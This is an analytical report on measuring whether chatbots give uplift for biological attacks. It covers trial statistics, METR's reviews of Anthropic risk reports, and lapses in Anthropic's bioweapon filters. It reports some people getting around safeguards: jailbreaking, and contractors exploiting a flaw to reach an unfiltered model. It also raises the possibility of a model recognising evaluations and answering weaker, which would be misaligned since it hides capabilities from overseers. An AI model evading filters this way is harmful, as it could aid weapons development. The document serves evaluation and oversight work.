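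To show that uplift is negligible, researchers must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they agree in advance is too small to matter. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. They can claim there is no meaningful uplift only if the top of that range is below the margin. An estimate of zero is not enough, because the range around it may extend above the margin. The bottom of the range matters less here, since a chatbot that hinders attackers is not a safety problem.

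### Two studies of planning on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND exercise from the summer of 2023 in which 12 teams of three played cultists, terrorists or mercenaries and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others each had a chatbot as well. RAND did not name the two chatbots. Four experts scored the plans' biology and four scored the operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and the researchers combined the scores into a measure of viability.

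The internet teams' plans scored 3.52 on average and the chatbot teams' plans 3.30. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 64% of the time. RAND wrote that its sample could have detected a change of about one point. But its figures imply a standard error of about 0.45, so an observed difference had to be about one point to be statistically significant, and the study would have missed a true gain of that size about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect runs from about −1.2 to +0.8. A gain of 0.8 would lift the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, out of the range RAND called "untenable" and into the one it called "problematic".

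The teams differed by much more than this. RAND added three teams with chatbots to one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, only four experts marked its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores. Judging from the chat logs, this team seems to have owed its result to careful reading of scientific papers, and little to the chatbot.

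Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's publicity was less careful and, as Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that language models do not add to the danger of biological attacks by non-state groups. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans. The conclusion also treats an interval that reaches +0.8 as zero.

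Casagrande may have been describing this trial when he told Schumer that the chatbot teams did significantly better on the operational side. If so, the final analysis did not support his claim. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.88 points higher on operations than the internet teams, a difference that chance could easily explain, and teams with the other scored 0.25 points lower.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study that tested individuals on shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Gryphon wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for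 the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant.

That verdict depended on how OpenAI corrected for multiple tests. Researchers who run many tests will get some false alarms, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Its five measures, five tasks and two groups of people made 50 combinations. If it corrected for all 50, a result counted as significant only when chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test.

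Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study had one obvious question, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate, and that the correction was the wrong way to answer it. He was right on the main point, because the correction reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss real effects, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

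Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compared this to tossing five tails in a row, which has a one in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, all five results would tend to favour GPT-4. He also pointed out that four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 succeeded on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. With so few successes, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

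Marcus could make his case because OpenAI had published its statistical method, though it withheld most of the tasks and the marking scheme as hazardous. Someone who had read only that GPT-4 gave no significant uplift would not have known that another common statistical test showed significant uplift.

OpenAI also limited the study to 100 people, partly because everyone who takes part in such an experiment learns something about making weapons. It acknowledged that with so few participants it could detect only very large effects.

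### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of AI assistance, which ran between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, done with a harmless virus, that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

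The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −9 to +6. The result is therefore consistent with chatbots nearly doubling a novice's chance of success or greatly reducing it.

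Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish, which would have made 75 people in each group enough. So few finished that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which from a 6.6% base means a rise to about 12%.

The study's other measures mostly favoured the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. But this was one of several comparisons, and it would not be significant under the strict standard OpenAI used. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

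Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It is still the best use of sparse data, and it gives an 85.5% probability that chatbots help on a typical task. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* correctly reported that the models "provided no significant uplift", but a reader could easily take that to mean the chatbots probably did not help.

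Outsiders can check more of this trial than of most. The team registered its plan before the participants started. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using NIST's public source of random numbers, at times announced in advance. Anyone can therefore check that nobody steered the more capable novices into one group. The team did lower the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended, but before it knew which participants had used chatbots.

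An advisory board weighed the risks of publishing the paper and approved its publication. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had one representative on the board. The paper states that funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, and it doesn't describe any funder veto over publication. Still, the Forum's seat on the board gave it some influence over whether the paper was published.

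*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, later changed the explanation for the result. Hong and colleagues had found that 60 people in the chatbot group requested materials for the DNA task and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 then assembled the DNA correctly. This suggested that poor manual technique was the problem. The new analysis of chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA and then used them at the bench. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

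The 41% may overstate the novices' manual skill, since people who chose correctly were perhaps also better with their hands. The recount doesn't change the main comparison of four successes with five, but it does affect how long the finding will hold. If clumsiness was the main obstacle, better chatbots might not help much. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A reviewer could not have discovered this from the scores alone.

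### How large a trial would have to be

For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ m²

where p is the success rate without a chatbot and m is the equivalence margin. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring that uplift is below the margin. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of reaching that verdict when the chatbot truly makes no difference. With a success rate of 6% and a margin of five points, n comes to about 280. The last column below assumes that everyone works the 156 hours that Active Site scheduled.

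| Largest rise treated as negligible | People per group | Hours of participants' time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 22,000 |
| 5 points | 280 | 87,000 |
| 2 points | 1,740 | 540,000 |
| 1 point | 7,000 | 2.2 million |

These figures are optimistic because they assume no uplift. If a chatbot really raised success from 6% to 8%, showing that the rise was under five percentage points would take about 900 people in each group.

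The same rough method gives an upper limit of +4.9 points for Active Site's trial, just low enough to rule out a five-point rise, but a method better suited to small counts gives +5.4, which is too high to rule it out. Either way, it would be wrong to choose five points as the threshold now and declare that the trial had passed. A trial of that size had only about a 37% chance of ruling out a five-point rise, and it came close partly because the internet group happened to do slightly better.

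Choosing the margin also requires a judgement about danger that cannot be derived from statistics. An increase of five percentage points from a base rate of 6% means that 11 of every 100 people who try succeed, instead of six. If success meant a usable weapon, hardly anyone would call that increase too small to matter. Success in a trial means much less, because the virus is harmless and someone else has equipped the laboratory, but nobody knows how much less. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear what level of increased access to information would be dangerous.

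Money is another obstacle, though perhaps a shrinking one. Walsh noted that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, and that company funding of such studies creates a perceived conflict of interest. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could pay for a very large trial, but up to two-thirds of the resources would come from companies with a stake in the result.

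### Problems that more participants would not solve

Poor elicitation can hide uplift in a trial of any size. One of the chatbots in the RAND exercise refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. OpenAI gave the biologists in its study a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, but gave the students the ordinary version, and the students who used it spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. In Active Site's trial, the filters were off and everyone had four hours of training, yet 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

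A study from Scale AI's research division, published the same month as Active Site's, suggests how much of a model's ability can be lost when novices use it. According to Hindustan Times, novices using chatbots scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer than the ones the novices used. The rest suggests that novices ignored or spoiled good answers, which they may do less often as they get used to the tools.

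The model itself could give weaker answers in a test than it gives to customers, if it had learned to recognise evaluations. A human trial is probably less exposed to this than an automated list of virology questions, because novices asking muddled questions over eight weeks look more like ordinary users. Testers would still have to check for it, since adding participants would only measure the weaker behaviour more precisely.

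Someone may also retrain the model later. Mouton and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or models without safeguards, and warned that future versions of these might be more capable and more willing to help. For an open-weight model, a null result covers only the version the testers used.

Trial participants are rarely much like attackers. Four-fifths of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and the rules barred participants from studying the tasks at home or asking anyone for help. OpenAI's students were older and more experienced than it had intended. A real group of attackers could pool its skills, work for years and care far more about succeeding than a paid volunteer does. Averages also hide the most dangerous people. If a chatbot did nothing for 99 novices and made the hundredth competent, a trial would show a rise of one percentage point.

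The tasks in a trial have to be harmless, so a trial cannot answer the most important question. Steph Guerra of RAND said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that nobody can test biology from start to finish, because that would mean having someone actually make a weapon. Active Site's trial supplied the laboratory and the materials and let people attempt the stages separately, so it could not show whether chatbots help someone obtain supplies or join the stages together. Transformer reported that most tests cover the making of a pathogen, and that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill hundreds of people on the Tokyo subway, but spread it badly. A chatbot that was no help with laboratory work might still have helped the cult with that later stage.

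Active Site's core sequence may also have been harder than an attacker's work would need to be, and a failure to find uplift on the hardest tasks does not limit how much uplift there could be on easier ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. As SecureBio staff, they may be inclined to see more risk than others do. But Active Site's data give them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned without a teacher to keep human cells alive, far more than the team had expected.

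Finally, new models come out faster than researchers can run and publish trials. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the models its participants had mainly used were most of a year old. Two months later, SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5. Its head of AI research, Jasper Götting, told the Financial Times (in an article reprinted by The Irish Times) that detecting a jump in biological ability typically takes "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

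### What a bounded finding can say

People who run such trials can fairly reply that decisions seldom need proof of zero uplift. Before Active Site had its results, experts and forecasters predicted that chatbots would raise completion of the core sequence from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. The upper end of the trial's interval was a gain of about 6 points. An official planning for a 15-point gain had good reason to reconsider, at least for the models of mid-2025.

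The reply holds only for a difference measured in percentage points. The forecasters also expected success to become 2.25 times as likely, and the trial could not exclude that, because its interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished in either group that a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio. A finding therefore has to state whether it limits the difference or the ratio.

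A limit's implications also depend on who bears the burden of proof. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because, as Hindustan Times put it, they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* defends acting early, arguing that it is unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding on safeguards. A weak trial leads to more protection under that policy, because it rules out so little, but to less under a policy of restricting models only after someone has demonstrated uplift. Both "no significant uplift" and "cannot rule out a near doubling" are true of Active Site's result, so a company could support either policy by choosing which to quote.

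An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the interval. For Active Site's trial, it could fairly state that 153 novices spent eight weeks on harmless stand-in tasks, and that access to unfiltered chatbots from mid-2025 changed the share who completed the core sequence by somewhere between −9 and +6 percentage points. It should add that the trial did not cover experts, groups working together, the purchase of materials or any later model. It could call the uplift negligible only if it had set a margin beforehand and the whole interval fell below it. Such a statement names no pathogen and describes no method, so an evaluator could safely publish one about a secret trial, even if the tasks, transcripts and marking scheme had to stay confidential.

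## Outside reviews of unredacted company risk reports

Readers of such a statement would still have to trust that the confidential material supported it. A second organisation can check this by reading a company's full report alongside the public version. The most developed procedure for doing so appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the reviews that followed it. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the parts about automated research and sabotage by AI models, not biology, but most of its procedure could apply to biology too.

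### The review of October 2025, step by step

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that showed its proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions. The METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also received a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, an evaluator that had tested an early version of the model.

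METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR knew about every tool or setting that improved the model's performance. A reviewer needs to ask such questions because even an unredacted report contains only what the company thought to include.

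METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. A single interview is weak evidence, but the chance that an employee will contradict its answers gives a company some reason to be careful.

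METR asked follow-up questions on five subjects, and Anthropic changed its answer on one of them. The company had first described a certain kind of training pressure on the model as negligible. When it investigated further, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report. METR could not have discovered this by comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts, because Anthropic itself had been mistaken. METR had to accept other answers on trust, such as the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another.

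Both documents went through several revisions. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems that were dropped. These fixes improved the report, but readers saw a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first submitted.

METR published its opinion on 28 October, about ten weeks after it received the draft. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing. METR said it had informally understood that the review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions.

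### The opinion on the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to assess how extensive the redactions were, whether Anthropic's public reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR answered all four points. It described the redactions as relatively small and listed their subjects, such as how Anthropic filters training data. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, which assures readers that the rest was not silently altered.

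METR accepted both of Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it had shared on this point, without publishing the evidence. A biology reviewer could use the same compromise. For example, readers could learn that a judgement depended on a laboratory trial with 40 novices without learning which procedure the novices had attempted.

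METR saw the missing text, and Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had also made all of it available to its internal reviewers and to technical employees more broadly. That gave more people a chance to object, although the additional readers all worked for the company. Sharing hazardous biology this widely would be harder, because each additional reader adds some risk.

### The two reviews of 2026

In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first covered the version it originally received, dated 11 February, and the second covered a revised version dated 3 March. METR recommended the first review to readers. Publishing both solves much of the problem with the earlier review, because outsiders can see what the company changed after criticism.

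METR again agreed with the conclusion, but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who reports before a model's release cannot use that evidence. Weeks without an incident are also less reassuring about biological weapons, since an attacker might spend months preparing before anyone noticed.

The next review, METR (2026), was more critical. It concluded in May that Anthropic's models probably posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but that the evidence in the company's February Risk Report was inadequate to show this. METR based its conclusion about the risk on its own tests and the model's public record instead.

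Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom, it reported, believed the model met the danger threshold. Five had initially given answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as reassuring. Someone reading only the public report could have criticised the size of the survey, but could not have found this error.

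METR published the criticism even though Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The company neither used the veto nor redacted anything. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which is a useful protection because readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block publication.

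The May review gave no opinion on redactions, because the February report contained none that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. METR did list a version with five extra passages among its evidence, but that was a version of the earlier sabotage report. The February report instead relied heavily on unpublished material, including the full survey. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether Anthropic should have left it out.

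### The GPT-5 review and the four-company report

METR had used a similar checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed on the forum LessWrong what the published version left out: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. His three-line list revealed nothing sensitive, and readers can tell from it that the checklist was probably the most important omission, since METR had depended on OpenAI's answers.

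The companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its secrets could appear in public. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response.

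But a company could leave the project without any announcement, at any time before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part alongside the four that stayed, and left after seeing an unflattering private report. The arrangement for the May review of Anthropic was better, because METR could say from the start that it was doing the review.

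Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stated that, apart from the cases noted in the report, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it depends entirely on METR's judgement of what was important.

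METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this had influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". This may have done little harm, since a careful writer would drop such claims anyway. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which is more worrying because an official or a customer might need them.

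### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with new information on biology. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the company had no record of which conversations the classifiers would have caught.

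The gap matters because Anthropic relies on the filters to keep the risk low. A model crosses the company's lower danger threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, records that the company thought its Mythos Preview model had probably crossed CB-1. Once a model can give such help, safety depends on preventing it from doing so. Anthropic also admitted that many of the outside firms supplying the contractors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

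After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read some of them.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Staff reported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
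| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse and only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The middle row is the weak point. Staff read 30 of that group's 378 flagged transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning, but by the usual 95% standard, the group could still include as many as about 35 concerning ones. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its suppliers, which would have given them a ready excuse for asking about pathogens. The conversations were short, but this is only partly reassuring because the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

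An outside biologist could improve on this check in a few weeks by reading the remaining 348 red-teaming transcripts and a random sample of those Sonnet 5 did not flag. Anthropic could also mix in transcripts already known to be dangerous, to find out how many Sonnet 5 misses.

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, which for about two weeks included Mythos Preview without blocking filters. Anthropic closed the route on the day of the tip and reviewed the logs.

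The gap had been open for most of its eleven months when Anthropic published its February report, which rated the risk from known weapons as very low. The company now says the rating should have been low rather than very low, because it had not considered the feedback platforms. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other similar problems exist.

A reviewer who only compared the full and public versions of the February report would have missed the gap, because neither version mentioned it. A METR-style checklist might have exposed it. If a reviewer had asked Anthropic to confirm that the filters ran on all traffic from outside the company and to list every exception, an engineer would have had to look for exceptions. Anthropic might still have answered wrongly, as it first did about training pressure in 2025.

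### The reworded threshold

Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons. It previously covered a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but the August report changed this to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models met the threshold.

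There is a fair argument for the change. A model that saves an expert a few hours of reading arguably gives significant help, but so does a good search engine. Testers can more easily compare a model with the expert it is supposed to replace. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted this as a reasonable main scenario. But he worried that Anthropic would now ignore other ways a model could help, and thought companies should need much stronger grounds to relax a rule when a model is about to break it. A reviewer's attestation that a model falls below a threshold can mislead readers unless it quotes the threshold and mentions any recent change to it.

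Readers can check some of the reasoning about novel weapons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates he cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

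Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of release was far too low, given the history of laboratory accidents. Outsiders can dispute the percentages, but only a reviewer with the withheld evidence could find out what they were based on and which actors Anthropic had in mind.

### The review by a Claude model

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of its August report, and published the review. The company gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, begins by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models. It describes the section the model examined as candid and largely faithful to the record.

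The review also criticized one part of the report as more reassuring than the full record supported, and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident, unrelated to biology, that the model rated among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. The review argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without making that change.

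Mythos 5 could search far more material than the documents and answers Anthropic gave METR in 2025. Its objection to the redaction was also more specific than anything in METR's 2025 opinion, which found the redactions reasonable. The exercise therefore seems worthwhile as an internal check.

However, the review was not independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the result. A company could run such a review several times and publish the mildest version. It could also unintentionally train a model to judge the company generously. An outside reviewer has a reputation to lose and can refuse to sign or resign publicly. METR or another organisation could still use the model to find relevant records and then read the originals.

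The redacted incident would be easy for an outside reviewer to assess. The reviewer could read the unredacted text, judge whether it could be summarized safely, and tell the public yes or no.

### Who has reviewed the biological sections

METR said in its May review that it had not examined the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and that it lacked the relevant expertise. Its 2025 review did not cover biology because Anthropic's pilot report had excluded the subject.

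The company's rules do not guarantee a review either. Version 3 of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of its risk reports, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That wording sets no deadline.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can also ask for an outside review. It had not done so when the August report came out. The Next Web describes this as a power to demand a review, while Mowshowitz describes it as authority to request one, a difference that would matter if the company objected. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should use the power for the next report at the latest, and the eleven-month gap in the biological filters seems reason enough not to wait.

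Outsiders have tested parts of what the biological section describes. Mowshowitz notes that UK AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. But testing the filters is different from checking whether the report describes them fairly. UK AISI's jailbreak tests, for example, would not have revealed that the filters were off for contractors.

SecureBio appears to have come closest to reviewing the biology. Its report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report describes an assessor who receives all the non-public data behind a risk determination, asks follow-up questions, and then publishes conclusions. This is essentially METR's procedure, and SecureBio has the biological knowledge that METR lacks.

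SecureBio also co-developed several of the automated biology tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an entry in the same digest of Anthropic's system card. It would know the tests' weaknesses well, but might be slow to conclude that they measure the wrong thing. Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop one set of these tests, on long virology tasks. Three of the few specialist evaluators in this field would therefore be checking conclusions based partly on their own work, so Anthropic or the Trust might do better to add a university virologist who did not work on the tests.

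## Scientific panels and journals that handled withheld biological findings

Scientific panels have the biological expertise that METR lacked, and governments asked them to judge secret or hazardous biological findings well before chatbots existed. Two American panels left unusually full records. One reviewed the science in the FBI's anthrax investigation and read only documents the public could later see. The other reviewed dangerous influenza research, heard a classified briefing, and had to keep most of what it learned confidential.

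### The review of the FBI's anthrax science

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died in July 2008, while the FBI was preparing to charge him, so no criminal court tested the evidence. Several experts doubted the findings and called for an independent review, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC: Data insufficient for firm conclusion in anthrax case* (2011). In September 2008 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to conduct one.

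For the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), a committee had to judge whether the FBI's scientific techniques were reliable and whether the FBI had drawn appropriate scientific conclusions from them. It was not to assess fingerprints, handwriting or interviews, or to give a view on anyone's guilt.

The FBI gave the committee about 9,000 pages that it could have withheld from the public under freedom-of-information law. The contract required the committee to place all of them in a file that anyone could ask to see when the report came out, so readers who distrusted the committee could examine the same papers themselves. Under these terms, the committee could not use anything that had to stay secret. No AI company has copied this arrangement. A company could not accept it for a transcript containing a working protocol,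 but it could for much else, such as the scores and statistical methods of a trial.

The FBI's documents were hard to use. The FBI did not explain in writing why its scientists had done each analysis, some sets of samples appeared under several code numbers, and some documents were redacted. The FBI always responded to questions, but the National Research Council reported that some answers were "minimal or terse" and that the FBI deflected other questions as intruding on the criminal case. The FBI also never gave the committee its scientific conclusions in writing, and what its officials said in presentations differed from what the Justice Department had told the public, so the committee had to piece together the claims it was supposed to check. Someone reviewing an AI company's evidence could avoid this by requiring the company to put its claims in writing before the review begins.

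In November 2010, after the Academies had finished a draft, the FBI told them that it had more material. *Science Review Of Anthrax Probe Extended*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, reported that the FBI delivered the material after receiving the draft and that the Academies postponed publication by about two months. The new material ran to 641 pages. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, then president of Lehigh University, complained in her *Opening Statement* (2011) that the FBI had produced it late despite repeated requests for everything relevant.

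The late material included information about samples from an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some tests had found DNA from the strain used in the letters and others had not, and nobody could grow the bacterium from the samples. The omission was significant because the inquiry was about where the spores came from. The committee added a section, a finding and a recommendation to its report.

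The FBI may have realised from the draft that the committee lacked something important, which is a good reason to show a draft to the holder of the evidence. It may also have hoped for a more favourable report. Gast told readers when the material had arrived and what it had changed, which let them consider both possibilities and was much more informative than simply listing 9,600 pages of evidence.

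The FBI's new information also pointed to classified documents. The committee decided not to review them because it was already behind schedule, it thought prompt publication was important, and it had agreed to use only material that could become public. It recommended that someone else review them. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) states that the committee could not comment on how classified information might have influenced the investigation. Leading scientists with top secret clearances had advised the FBI for several years, but they were part of the effort under review, and the committee did not see the classified material they had worked with.

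### A conclusion narrower than the FBI's

The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories around the world had shared for research. To find the source, the FBI collected 1,070 samples of the strain from 20 laboratories and tested for four mutations it had found in the letter spores. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, told reporters that eight of the 947 samples tested had all four mutations, according to CIDRAP News. All eight reportedly traced back to a single flask in Ivins's custody. Much later, an AI company hired Relman to test its chatbot.

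The committee found several gaps in this evidence. The FBI's instructions to the laboratories were too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared samples the same way. Laboratories had also exchanged and mixed their stocks. The same mutations could have arisen independently in another batch, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. Even if the flask was the original source, the spores in the letters had not come straight from it, because someone would have had to grow more first. The committee concluded that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Gast said the committee could not put a number on the probability.

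The committee's most useful device was a long table that set the government's claims beside its own findings. Some of the main entries, shortened, are these:

| Subject | Justice Department, 2010 | Committee, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the spores | Science "conclusively identified" the flask as the parent material | Consistent with the flask, but not proved |
| Coverage of the sample collection | Comprehensive for the Ames strain | No basis for saying so |
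| A disputed sample from Ivins | Could not have come from the flask if he had followed instructions | Evidence weaker than stated |
| Skill of the sender | Significant technical skill | No significant conclusion possible |
| Genetic engineering | None | Agreed |

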